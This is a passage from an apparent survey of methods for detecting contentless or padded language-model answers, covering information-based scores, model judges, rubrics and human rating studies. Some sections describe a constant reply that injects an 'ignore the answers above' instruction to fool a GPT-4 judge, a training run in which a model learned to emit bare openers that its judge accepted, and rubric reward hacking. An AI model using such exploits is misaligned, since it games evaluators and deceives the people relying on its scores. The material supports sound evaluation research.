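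The results also depend on the model that does the rewriting. When Xu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Llama 3.2 90B in this step, GEM's correlation with the instructor's grades fell to 0.27. Rephrasing by Llama 3.1 now raised the scores by 0.12 standard deviations, and adding the stock introductions raised them by 0.14. By the data-processing inequality, neither change can add information, so the increases came from errors in the estimate.

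Xu and colleagues also compared GEM with GPT-4o's ratings on Yelp reviews of 300 restaurants. Replacing a review with one of a different restaurant lowered GEM by 0.52 standard deviations, and deleting half the sentences lowered it by 0.39. GPT-4o's rating fell by 0.20 after the swap and by 1.25 after the deletion. GEM was therefore more sensitive than GPT-4o to whether a review fitted its restaurant, and less sensitive to how complete the review looked.

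The choice of synopsis can reverse a ranking. Xu and colleagues used their measures to compare reviews by about 20 language models with reviews by people. Several large models beat the human average when the synopsis was the abstract, but the human reviewers came first when it also summarised the strengths and weaknesses that the reviewed paper's authors mentioned. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong models repeat the authors' own assessment, while people leave it out because writing it down takes effort.

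### Comparing answers to different questions

GEM needs a model that reveals the probabilities of its tokens, and many commercial services don't provide them. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, proposed a measure that needs only a model's verdict on a pair of texts. They show a language model two responses and ask whether both seem to come from the same task or source. Some pairs really do share a source, while others combine responses to different sources. The score is:

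TVD-MI = share of matching pairs recognised + share of mismatched pairs rejected − 1

This equals the rate of correct matches minus the rate of false ones. TVD, or total variation distance, measures here how well the best possible judge could tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. It is 0 if that judge could only guess and 1 if it would always be right. A real model is not the best possible judge, but *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that the difference between the two rates can never exceed the true TVD. A weak judge will therefore tend to underestimate the shared information.

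Suppose a tester removes the word "basil" from a specific answer and a vague one, then uses a model to compare each with other answers about storing basil and with answers about storing other foods. The model matches the specific answer with 90% of the basil answers and 5% of the others, so that answer scores 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. The model also matches the vague answer with 90% of the basil answers, since nothing in it conflicts with them. But it matches the vague answer with 80% of the answers about other foods, so that answer scores only 0.10.

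One matching pair and one mismatched pair are not enough, because they can only give a score of 1, 0 or −1, and a false-match rate of 5% is one error in 20 comparisons. Comparing every answer with every other soon takes a lot of compute, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. Robertson and Koyejo made 870 comparisons for each source text.

They tested the measure on two translation datasets, seven summarisation datasets and one set of ICLR reviews. For each, they gave GPT-4o mini about 30 instructions. Some were to do the task faithfully, some to do it faithfully in an unusual style, some to distort the content deliberately, and some to make minimal effort, such as by writing a generic summary that would suit many articles. GPT-4o mini also judged the pairs.

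On average, TVD-MI scored the good-faith responses above the distorted and low-effort ones in all ten datasets, but individual pairs were harder to separate. Robertson and Koyejo calculated how often a pair of faithful responses scored above a pair in which one response was distorted or low-effort. Chance would give 50%. The result was 70% to 77% for translations and summaries but only 54% for reviews.

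The averages for low-effort responses alone show the same contrast. On news summaries, low-effort responses scored 0.386 and faithful ones scored 0.702. On reviews, the scores were 0.894 and 0.901. Robertson and Koyejo attribute the difficulty with reviews to how much a review leaves out, since each paper is about 20 times as long as its review. Another likely reason is that all the generated reviews followed a template that began with a summary of the paper. Even a low-effort review therefore probably named the subject, which is enough to match it with another review of the same paper.

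To detect contentless answers, a tester should therefore choose mismatched questions that are close to the original. If the mismatched questions were about car repairs, the model would reject nearly all of their answers, and the vague basil answer would score almost as high as the specific one. Questions about parsley or lettuce make a harder comparison, as do other questions about basil. Since the choice affects every score, the tester should use the same questions for all models.

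Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a version that relies less on recognising the subject. They split the reference into atomic claims and use a model to check whether the answer supports each one. They then repeat this with a reference for an unrelated question and subtract the second result from the first. Suppose the basil reference contains four claims, about water, covering, the fridge and black leaves. If the score is the difference between the shares of claims supported, a specific answer that supports three of the four and none in the unrelated reference scores 0.75. A vague answer that only names the herb supports none and scores 0. Generic advice such as "check it often" tends to support claims in both references, so it cancels out.

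### Clichés, shared errors and original answers

All these measures need a suitable reference. A restaurant has many reviews and a conference paper has several, but a question about someone's own colleague may have no other informed answer. A tester could use a second language model to write a reference, but the measure might then reward habits that models share. Xu and colleagues warn that if every review came from GPT-4o, GEM might unfairly give GPT-4o the highest score.

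A model-written synopsis may not remove those shared habits. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) measured how much information two models' answers still shared after accounting for another sample from one of the models. On four datasets of preferences and labels, they shared more information than random answers did. References written by informed people are safer, provided those people did not use a model to write them.

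Clichés get undeserved credit only when they belong to the topic. "Check it regularly" appears in answers to all kinds of questions, so it makes little difference to GEM and matches unrelated answers in TVD-MI. But if the answer and the reference both contain "Basil is a delicate herb", it counts as shared information, although the asker could have assumed it. Adding such remarks to the synopsis removes this credit in GEM-S, but someone has to think of them first, as with Core's list of obvious claims.

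An original answer can score too low. The reply that basil will keep for months if chopped and frozen in olive oil is specific and useful, but it does little to help predict a reference about stems and water, so it may score as low as the vague answer. References that recommend different methods would reduce this risk. In Robertson and Koyejo's test on news articles, summaries written by people scored 0.636, while the model's faithful summaries scored 0.702. The human summaries were also less than half as long, so the gap may come from both length and differences in content.

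The measures also don't show whether an answer is true. Two answers that both recommend the fridge share plenty of information, even if the advice is wrong. Robertson and Koyejo state that their measure captures information shared with peers, "not correctness". In their results, news summaries with invented hints of a conspiracy scored 0.623, almost as high as the human ones, while summaries with altered facts scored 0.371, about the same as the low-effort ones. A low score can therefore come from an empty answer, a false one or an original one, and a tester has to read the answer or check its claims to find out which.

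A model could also exploit the measure by adding as much detail as possible about the subject, whether or not it helps the asker. The data-processing inequality does not rule this out, because the extra detail is new information rather than a reworking of the old answer. Robertson and Koyejo did not test this exploit.

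## Asking another model to judge

A tester who can't read thousands of low-scoring answers can give them to a model judge. The judge needs no reference answer or list of obvious claims, and the tester can describe in plain words what it should look for. Its verdicts depend heavily on the criteria in the prompt.

### Four kinds of verdict

The simplest method is to ask the judge for an overall score. In MT-Bench, a set of 80 tasks for chatbots, a judge scores answers from 1 to 10. Each answer takes one call to the judge, and the scores are easy to average and compare over time. But the score mixes content with accuracy, tone and polish, and in the GEM experiments GPT-4o rated reviews based only on a paper's abstract above human reviews.

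In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers, so it doesn't have to interpret a numeric scale. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) cites figures in which GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human raters 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for individual people. GPT-4 tended to pick the first answer and Llama 3 70B the last, so a tester should run each comparison in both orders. A bigger problem for detecting contentless answers is that one answer wins even when both are empty, and judges sometimes prefer the vaguer one.

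A checklist breaks the verdict into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer gives a dose, so the result shows what is missing. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source framework for this kind of judging, sends each criterion to each judge in a separate call, so ten criteria and three judges take 30 calls per answer. People can agree on checklist results. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of long research reports, pairs of annotators checked 3,695 combinations of a report and a criterion. Their kappa was 0.841, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge cost about $0.27 per report.

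The tester can also ask the judge to copy out the empty passages. A person can then check each one directly, and the tester can calculate how much of the answer is empty. This works best for padding. If an answer's main fault is an omission, such as a missing drug dose, there may be no particular passage to mark.

### Experts and editors on "slop"

"Slop" is a popular word for low-quality text that seems to come from AI. Shaib and colleagues asked 19 people, mostly from language processing, writing and related fields, to define it, then grouped the definitions into seven faults under three themes.

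| Theme | Fault | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | Many words with little information, including statements that would fit almost any context |
| Information utility | Relevance | Text that does not address the question or task |
| Information quality | Factuality | False, invented or misleading claims |
| Information quality | Bias | One-sided claims, or no point of view where the text needs one |
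| Style | Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns |
| Style | Coherence | Poor organisation or ideas that do not connect |
| Style | Tone | Unnatural, wordy or needlessly complex language |

Contentless answers fall under two of the faults that Shaib and colleagues associate with slop, relevance and density. Nine of the experts mentioned relevance, more than any other fault, and five mentioned density, which Shaib and colleagues expanded to include vagueness. In their example of a relevance fault, someone wants to improve their marathon time, and the reply praises running for its effects on the heart, mood and weight. Slop is a broader category than contentless answers, since a text can also be called slop for being false or clumsy.

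Shaib and colleagues then hired professional copy-editors for $35 to $45 an hour. Five took part in a pilot round and discussed where they disagreed, and three of them, each with at least 15 years of experience, continued. They read news articles averaging 871 words, some written by people and some by models, and answers of about 55 words to real search queries. For each text, an editor first judged whether it was slop overall, then marked the faulty passages and named the faults. All three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers so that the researchers could measure their agreement.

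The editors mostly agreed on which passages were faulty. Regardless of the fault named, the share of one editor's marked passages that overlapped with another's was 0.80, 0.67 and 0.64 for the three pairs. These figures are slightly high because the measure counts it as full agreement when neither editor marked anything. But the editors agreed only about as much as chance would produce on whether the whole text was slop, with kappas of −0.12, 0.11 and 0.01.

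The editors seem to have disagreed about how many faults make a text slop. Texts with more marked passages were more likely to be labeled slop, but one editor marked about three passages per text and another marked ten. A tester who wants consistent labels should therefore ask about particular passages or faults rather than the whole text.

All seven faults helped predict the overall label, and relevance was the strongest predictor. On the short answers alone, factual errors and poor structure predicted the label best. Shaib and colleagues suggest that density and relevance may have mattered less there because the texts were short. Findings about empty paragraphs in long articles may therefore not carry over to short answers.

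### When agreement figures mislead

Cohen's kappa and a newer measure, Gwet's AC1, both use this formula:

agreement beyond chance = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of texts on which two people agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The two measures differ only in how they calculate *p*ₑ, but for a rare label their results can differ widely. For density faults, one pair of editors in the slop study had a kappa of 0.37 and an AC1 of 0.94. The following counts for their 55 shared texts reproduce both figures.

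| | Second editor marks density | Second editor does not |
|---|---|---|
| First editor marks density | 1 | 2 |
| First editor does not | 1 | 51 |

The editors agree on 52 of the 55 texts, or 94.5%. Kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each editor says yes and no. Since both nearly always say no, they would agree by chance on 3/55 × 2/55 + 52/55 × 53/55, or 91.3%, of the texts. That leaves very little room for improvement on chance, and three disagreements use up most of it:

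κ = (0.945 − 0.913) / (1 − 0.913) = 0.37

AC1 defines chance agreement as 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of texts that the two editors mark. Here *q* is about 0.045, so chance agreement is 8.7% and AC1 is 0.94.

AC1 can be misleading too. If the second editor had never marked a density fault, the two editors would still have agreed on 52 texts and AC1 would still be 0.94, but kappa would drop to 0. For rare labels, Pawar and colleagues avoid kappa and report positive agreement, which ignores the texts that neither person marked. It is twice the number of texts both people marked, divided by that doubled number plus the number of texts only one person marked. For the two editors it is 2/(2 + 3), or 0.40. The simplest safeguard is to publish all four counts: the texts marked by both editors, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither.

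Agreement on density across all three editors had an AC1 of 0.55, above the 0.5 that Shaib and colleagues treat as dependable. But the two pairs that included the third editor, who marked density far more often, had AC1s of only 0.23 and 0.30. Much of the 0.55 comes from the other two editors agreeing that a fault was absent.

Rarity does not explain the disagreement about the overall label, although Shaib and colleagues attribute the low kappas partly to it. The editors called 36% of the texts slop on average, and AC1 was also low, between 0.07 and 0.21, though somewhat higher for news articles alone, at 0.12 to 0.42.

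### Software and judges on the same texts

Shaib and colleagues first tried to predict the overall label from measurable features of the text. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen slop text scores above a randomly chosen acceptable one, where 0.5 is guessing. The best results were 0.64 and 0.68, from two statistical methods that used only grammatical features, such as the depth of sentence structure and the number of noun phrases. A detector built on such features would mostly recognise a style, which a writer could change without adding content.

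They then gave three models the editors' guide and asked whether each text was slop. Precision is the share of the texts a model flagged that people had also called slop, and recall is the share of the texts people had called slop that the model also flagged.

| Judge | Kappa with people | Precision | Recall | Texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 3% |
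| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 7% |

The editors called 34% of these texts slop, so flagging texts at random would give a precision of about 0.34. GPT-5 did little better. However, its kappa of 0.01 is no worse than the kappa between two of the editors, and even an excellent judge would score poorly against labels this inconsistent. The results show more clearly that all three models were much more lenient than the editors.

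The judges also did badly at marking passages. Of the text GPT-5 marked, 14% matched the editors' marks, and GPT-5 found 11% of the text the editors had marked. Adding five worked examples to the prompt did not help. Qwen 7B, a much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task, reached 32% and 30% on the same two measures.

The results look far better when GPT-5 gets a separate prompt for each fault. Its average F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.84 for whether an article contained a marked passage and reached 0.90 for density. But the editors had marked at least one passage in 82% of the articles, so a judge that always answered yes would have a precision of 0.82, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.90.

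That is apparently how GPT-5 got its density score, because it marked a density fault in every article, while the editors marked one in 32% of them. Across all faults, GPT-5 marked 374 passages and the editors marked 135, but GPT-5 matched only 3% of the text the editors had marked. Asking about one fault at a time made GPT-5 less lenient, but there is little sign that its verdicts became more accurate.

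### Replies with no content that judges accepted

In 2024 Zheng and colleagues showed that a "null model", a program that returns the same text to every request and answers none of them, could beat leading models on popular benchmarks. With GPT-4 as the judge, its length-adjusted win rate was 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 requests, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. It also scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

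The constant reply imitated the judge's own prompt. It contained an instruction to ignore the answers above it, followed by a fake request, "Output nothing", and two fake empty answers. Since the two looked identical, GPT-4 picked the first, which the researchers had labelled as theirs. This text alone had a win rate of 76.8%, and an automated search for a better opening string raised it further. A filter for improbable text did not reliably catch the cheating replies.

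GPT-4's misjudgments came from the format rather than a general preference for empty text. Replies that were the same for every request and contained only self-praise, such as claims to be concise and well organised, won less than 1% of comparisons. But those replies had nothing to do with the requests, which makes them easier to reject than a contentless answer that stays on topic.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that judges made a more basic mistake, marking replies correct when they contained no answer. The researchers noticed this when a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking correct. They then tested a range of judges on ten such replies, including a single colon and a single space. The judges were given each question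 with its correct answer and had to decide whether the reply matched. The table shows how often they wrongly accepted a reply, on average and for the worst combination of reply and question set.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, retrained by Zhao and colleagues | 0.1% | 2.9% |

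Some larger judges made this mistake more often than smaller ones. Among the Qwen models that otherwise judged well, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters made it least often. Asking for reasoning first and taking a majority vote lowered the average rate of the mistake to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter model but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Removing the question from the prompt nearly eliminated the mistake on some mathematics sets, but a judge needs to see the question to tell whether an answer is contentless.

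Retraining the judge worked best. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these sentences as wrong. Many of them just restate the problem, for example by saying that the task is to find an average, so they are short contentless answers. The retrained judge rejected almost all the test replies, which had not been in its training data, and still agreed with people on ordinary answers (kappa 0.90). A developer could train a judge on longer contentless answers in the same way.

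These experiments used judges from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may reject a lone colon, which a tester can check in a few minutes. Noticing that a real answer leaves something out is harder. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared three judges with clinicians on whether a chatbot's medical answers were complete, and found that the judges still did badly. Their AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, with GPT-5 Mini the best. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read more than 90% of all the answers. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time.

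### How a rubric lets generic advice pass

A rubric is the list of criteria that a judge applies. Suppose someone writes, "I run 30 miles a week and my best marathon is 4 hours 10 minutes. How do I get under four hours?" Two models reply:

- **Generic:** "To get under four hours, train consistently, pace yourself well and recover properly, because endurance builds gradually."
- **Specific:** "Aim for 9:05 a mile, build from 30 miles a week to 40 over ten weeks, and run the last six miles of every other long run at that pace."

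A generic reply could score higher than a specific one even under a reasonable rubric, such as the prompts that Pawar and colleagues wrote for Grice's maxims. An answer passes on Quality if it provides explanations and fails if it states facts without explaining them. The generic reply contains a "because", so it could pass, while the specific one gives no reasons and could fail. For Relation, the judge must decide whether the answer directly addresses the question, and the generic reply at least appears to.

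Only the Quantity prompt could reliably catch the generic reply, because it fails answers that omit critical information. But the judge has to work out what information is critical for a runner, because the prompt doesn't specify it. Two people who checked the judge's Quantity labels accepted 71% and 82% of them, compared with 94% and 92% for Quality. Pawar and colleagues designed the prompts to study how models frame their answers, and the judge was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Still, many general rubrics have the same weakness, since words such as "helpful", "thorough" and "well explained" also fit a well-written answer with no content.

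### A checklist for one question

The alternative is to list the particulars that a given question demands. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) contrasts the general criterion "include all relevant clinical facts" with one that asks for the acetaminophen dose for a user who weighs 50 kg. A judge can check the second without deciding what is relevant. A checklist for the runner's question might look like this:

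| Criterion | Generic reply | Specific reply |
|---|---|---|
| Required: gives a target pace of 9:09 a mile or faster | No | Yes |
| Required: names at least one change to training, with an amount | No | Yes |
| Bases the change on the 30 miles a week or the 4:10 | No | Yes |
| Says how long the change should take | No | Yes |
| Must not: tells the runner to increase mileage sharply at once | Avoids it | Avoids it |

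The second criterion is worded as "at least one change" so that an unusual but useful plan can pass. A checklist that required longer runs would penalise a good answer about speed training.

Some criteria have to be compulsory because of how rubrics usually add up. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which *sᵢ* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *i* and 0 if not, and *wᵢ* is the criterion's weight:

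score = Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / Σ (positive *wᵢ*), limited to between 0 and 1

Behaviours to avoid have negative weights. With this formula, easy criteria can make up for a missing critical one. If the tester kept only the two required criteria and added three easy ones with equal weight (on topic, clearly written, gives a reason), the generic reply would score 3/5, or 0.6, and pass at any threshold up to that. Setting the score to zero whenever a reply misses a required criterion prevents this.

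Checklists seldom include enough criteria for what an answer must not contain. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorted 12,956 criteria from rubrics for 500 prompts and found that 90.2% rewarded an answer for containing something, while 8.6% checked that something was absent. A model can meet many of the criteria that reward inclusion by listing everything it can about a subject.

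Requiring specific details can also reward making them up. In an example from *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), the evidence could not settle the question, but an answer that stated a probability of 0.0% scored 64 points more than an honest one. The runner's checklist should therefore let an answer meet a criterion by naming the missing fact that prevents a recommendation, such as whether the runner has a recent injury, but not by saying only "It depends on your circumstances."

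The wording of a criterion can influence the verdict whatever the answer contains. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a program trained to predict judges' verdicts from the rubric's text alone did better than chance. Some of this effect may be harmless, since some criteria are harder to meet. A tester can check for harmful effects by running the checklist on a blank reply, a reply containing only the word "Solution", and a good answer to a different question. Any required criterion that these replies meet needs rewriting.

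### Who should write the checklist

Writing a checklist for every question takes expert time, so developers often have a model do it. In *RubricBench* (2026), Gemini chose the better of two answers 83% of the time with checklists written by people and 54% of the time with generated ones (guessing would give 50%). Two people who judged 100 of the same pairs were right 92% of the time with the human-written checklists and 61% with the generated ones. Since people also did badly with the generated checklists, most of the fault lies in the checklists rather than the judge.

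Newer models have not closed the gap between self-written and human-written checklists. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 60.3% on the same benchmark with its own checklists, barely more than the 59.0% an open model scored with its own. The open model scored 83.1% with human-written checklists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a generated rubric may be worse than having none.

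*RubricRAG* (2026) found that generated checklists tend to be generic. They can therefore miss the specifics that a contentless answer lacks. They can also look better than they are. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, one Qwen model's checklists overlapped moderately with experts' checklists, and the resulting scores correlated with the experts' scores. But revising answers to pass the generated checklists did not improve their scores on the experts' checklists.

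A more detailed rubric helps only if the detail comes from someone who knows what the question requires, or from data that shows it. In the study of medical answers, finer rubrics made judges stricter or more lenient but no better at ranking complete answers above incomplete ones. *RubricRAG* improved generated checklists by giving the model human-written ones for similar questions. *Support Vector Rubrics* selected criteria by how well they separated good answers from close rivals, and came within 0.3 points of the human-written checklists overall. It still lagged on rare, high-stakes distinctions such as safety caveats, so an expert should write those criteria first.

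## Whether human raters penalise contentless answers

Developers usually check a model judge by comparing its ratings with people's, and they train reward models directly on people's choices. Both practices rely on the assumption that people rate answers with little content poorly. The most careful test of a related assumption looked at how people judge peer reviews of scientific papers.

### Padded peer reviews

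Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, ran the test at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. They took one review of each of ten papers and wrote a longer version by hand. They turned section headings into introductory sentences, repeated the summary in other sections, wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers as text and copied in the paper's abstract. The longer versions averaged 755 words, up from 268, but contained no new assessment of the paper.

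The 458 evaluators had been reviewers, or meta-reviewers who oversee them, at the same conference. They worked in related areas but had not handled these papers. Each evaluator received a paper and one review of it, either the original or the padded version, chosen at random. Evaluators rated the padded reviews higher on every measure.

| Rating | Scale | Gain from padding | Chance that the padded version scored higher |
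|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 7 points | 0.56 | 64% |
| Coverage | 5 points | 0.83 | 71% |
| Constructiveness | 5 points | 0.37 | 60% |
| Substantiation | 5 points | 0.31 | 59% |
| Understanding | 5 points | 0.25 | 57% |

The last column counts a tie as half, so it would show 50% if padding had no effect. The gain in coverage is about a fifth of that scale's range. Evaluators had to say whether the review "covers all the required aspects", and a review with plenty of text in every box may look as though it does. Padding raised the meta-reviewers' overall scores by 0.39 points and the reviewers' by 0.58, but there were only 124 meta-reviewers, so the difference could be due to chance.

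Goldberg and colleagues padded reviews with text that added no content, but they kept everything useful in the originals. The result shows that evaluators rewarded the padding, but it leaves open whether they would prefer an empty review to a full one. The evaluators were also volunteers who knew that they were in a study and that their scores would have no consequences.

An older study that Goldberg and colleagues cite comes closer to testing content. Researchers sent reviewers an invented manuscript with known flaws, then asked journal editors to rate the reviews. The ratings rose somewhat with the number of flaws a reviewer reported. Raters can therefore respond to both content and padding.

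### Length in votes on chatbots

People who compare chatbots also favour length. On Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena, a user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula that turns these votes into a ranking:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference)

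Here σ is the same function that links a reward model's scores to people's choices, and γ is the weight that best fits the votes. For length, the style difference starts from the gap between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens gives about 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, and about 0.33 when they have 40 and 20.

Length mattered far more than headings, bold text or lists. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later analysis by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, gives length a weight of 0.24 and each formatting feature 0.03 or less. Controlling for style moved GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini below most of the leading models of the time in the ranking, and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

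Votes alone can't show whether users liked the extra words or the information in them. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, makes this point about a larger analysis of the same site, covering 85,257 votes from 2024 and 2025. Caoui's main estimates imply that a user with average tastes would have a 67% chance of choosing an answer about 1,200 tokens longer than its rival, if the two were otherwise alike. But a complete answer to a complicated question needs more words than a superficial one, so part of that preference is probably for completeness.

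Caoui also had a language model label each answer's tone as assertive, neutral or tentative. By the same calculation, a tentative answer would beat a neutral one only about 45% of the time. The tentative group included useful suggestions that began "You could try" as well as plain admissions of ignorance, so this result doesn't clearly show a penalty for vagueness. A user who votes against "I don't know" may be penalising missing content, honesty or both.

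### Experiments on explanations and tone

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length and hedging of the text accompanying a model's answers. They showed 179 people questions with a model's answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Each answer came with a long explanation, a short one or only a statement of confidence, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the statements of confidence alone had about nine.

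People trusted an answer more with a short explanation than with none, and more still with a long one. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with no explanation. Guessing would give 50%. Most participants knew little about the multiple-choice questions and had few ways to check an explanation. When participants had to choose an answer themselves, they picked the model's 82% of the time.

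Hedges also had a strong effect, with "I am not sure" lowering people's confidence for every model and question type. When Steyvers and colleagues selected only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers who mark down a hedged answer may therefore be using real information about its reliability. A tester measuring emptiness has to separate that reaction from how much the answer says.

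Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied how tone affects people's ability to find faults. They gave five models hidden instructions to write in a cautious, assertive, simple or complex style, and collected ratings of 1,500 summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. Crowdworkers marked the faults, and the researchers checked 300 of the answers more carefully themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a fault.

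| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Repetition, crowdworkers | Repetition, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 3.2% | 15.2% |

The crowdworkers thought the assertive answers had the fewest factual errors, but the researchers found errors in about a quarter of them, more than in the answers written without an instruction. The repetition columns are more relevant to padding, and they show that crowdworkers missed most of the repetition in assertive answers and in answers full of long words. The researchers' figures come from only about 60 answers per instruction, so small differences between the rows may be due to chance.

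Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, and the cautious answers received the worst ratings. Some of that penalty may have been for missing content. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the answers tended to be shorter and contain fewer factual claims. One cautious answer to a question about how to make sloe gin included a disclaimer of limited knowledge and described ordinary gin instead, so it deserved a low rating.

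In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each of ten faults lowered an answer's overall rating. Refusal lowered it most, and false statements lowered it much less. The ten faults did not include saying too little, so a fluent but vague answer that stayed on topic could have passed every check. Ratings also rose with length until repetition became noticeable.

### Varying specificity directly

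For *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji used a model to write deliberately flawed answers, then had crowdworkers, experts and other models compare them. The raters preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short. They penalised missing material when an answer's shortness made it visible, but the length of a contentless answer of normal length would not reveal what is missing.

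Goren and colleagues, who studied replacing doubtful claims with more general ones, ran a blinded comparison of the original answers and the generalised versions. The judges were told not to favour an answer for its length. For GPT-5.2, they preferred the more specific original in 12 of 20 comparisons and the general version in 3, with 5 ties. In many of the comparisons the general version lost, the judges considered the two answers about equally correct, but the original had more detail or was better organised.

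This is the most direct evidence that comparing answers can expose vagueness, but most of the judges were language models. One person also labelled 30 pairs and agreed with the models' majority on 25. An experiment that showed many people the same answer at several levels of detail, keeping length and tone constant, would answer the question better than either study.

### Lectures, personality sketches and profound nonsense

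Older psychology experiments used material that was closer to empty. In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor, introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, and had him lecture on game theory in the education of doctors. He had prepared a talk full of contradictions, invented words and irrelevant remarks, and he delivered it with warmth and humour. The audiences, 55 mental-health professionals, educators and administrators in all, mostly rated the lecture favourably.

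The experiment had no comparison lecture with real content and no test of learning. Many of the questions were about delivery, such as whether the speaker seemed interested in his subject, which he did. Later researchers filled some of these gaps by filming lectures that varied separately in content and expressiveness. In 1982 Philip Abrami and colleagues pooled the results and found that expressiveness had a large effect on students' ratings and a small one on their test scores, while the reverse was true of content.

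In 2014 Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original film to new groups of students, who also rated the lecture favourably but did not believe they had learned from it. The 1973 audience may have felt the same. If so, the questionnaire was partly at fault, because it recorded enjoyment but had no question about learning, which would have exposed the lecture.

In a 1949 experiment, Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and later handed each of them a sketch supposedly based on the results. Every student got the same vague sketch, with most of its sentences taken from an astrology book. On average, they rated its accuracy at 4.26 out of 5. Psychologists have reproduced this result many times and call it the Forer effect or the Barnum effect.

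The students could reasonably rate the sketch as accurate, because its statements were true of nearly everyone. Their mistake was thinking that it described them in particular. *Heuristic Reasoning in AI* (2024) uses a better question in its version for language models, asking each model how much better a statement applies to it than to a typical language model. Raters could likewise judge whether an answer fits their question better than it would fit most others.

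Flattery makes the effect stronger. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes an experiment in which fictitious predictions about people seemed more valid, personal, reliable and useful when they were positive. Goldberg and colleagues found a similar bias among scientists, who rated reviews that recommended accepting their papers 1.41 points higher than reviews of similar length and quality that recommended rejection. This difference is more than twice the effect of padding.

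The Barnum effect may also help explain why fortune-telling with chatbots is popular. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) looks at Chinese social media users who ask models such as DeepSeek for readings. It suggests that these users fit general statements to their own lives, remember the details that came true and forget the rest. They are also more likely to post about a striking success than a dull failure. Praise in voluntary comments is therefore poor evidence that an answer had content.

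In 2015, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues published people's ratings of sentences that had no intended meaning. A program had assembled impressive words into grammatical sentences such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty." The average rating in the first experiment was about 2.6, on a scale where 2 meant "somewhat profound" and 3 "fairly profound". People who did better on tests of reasoning gave lower ratings. Pennycook and colleagues had also used the method with a group of 198 people, and *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) repeated it on several language models.

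The scale may have raised the ratings. Four of its five options describe a sentence as at least somewhat profound, and none describes it as meaningless. Craig Dalton, a public-health physician, objected that a reader can find real meaning in a random sentence. That objection is weaker when the reader has asked for advice, because someone who asks how to store basil may find meaning in a reflection on the delicacy of herbs and still not learn how to store it.

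### When raters notice

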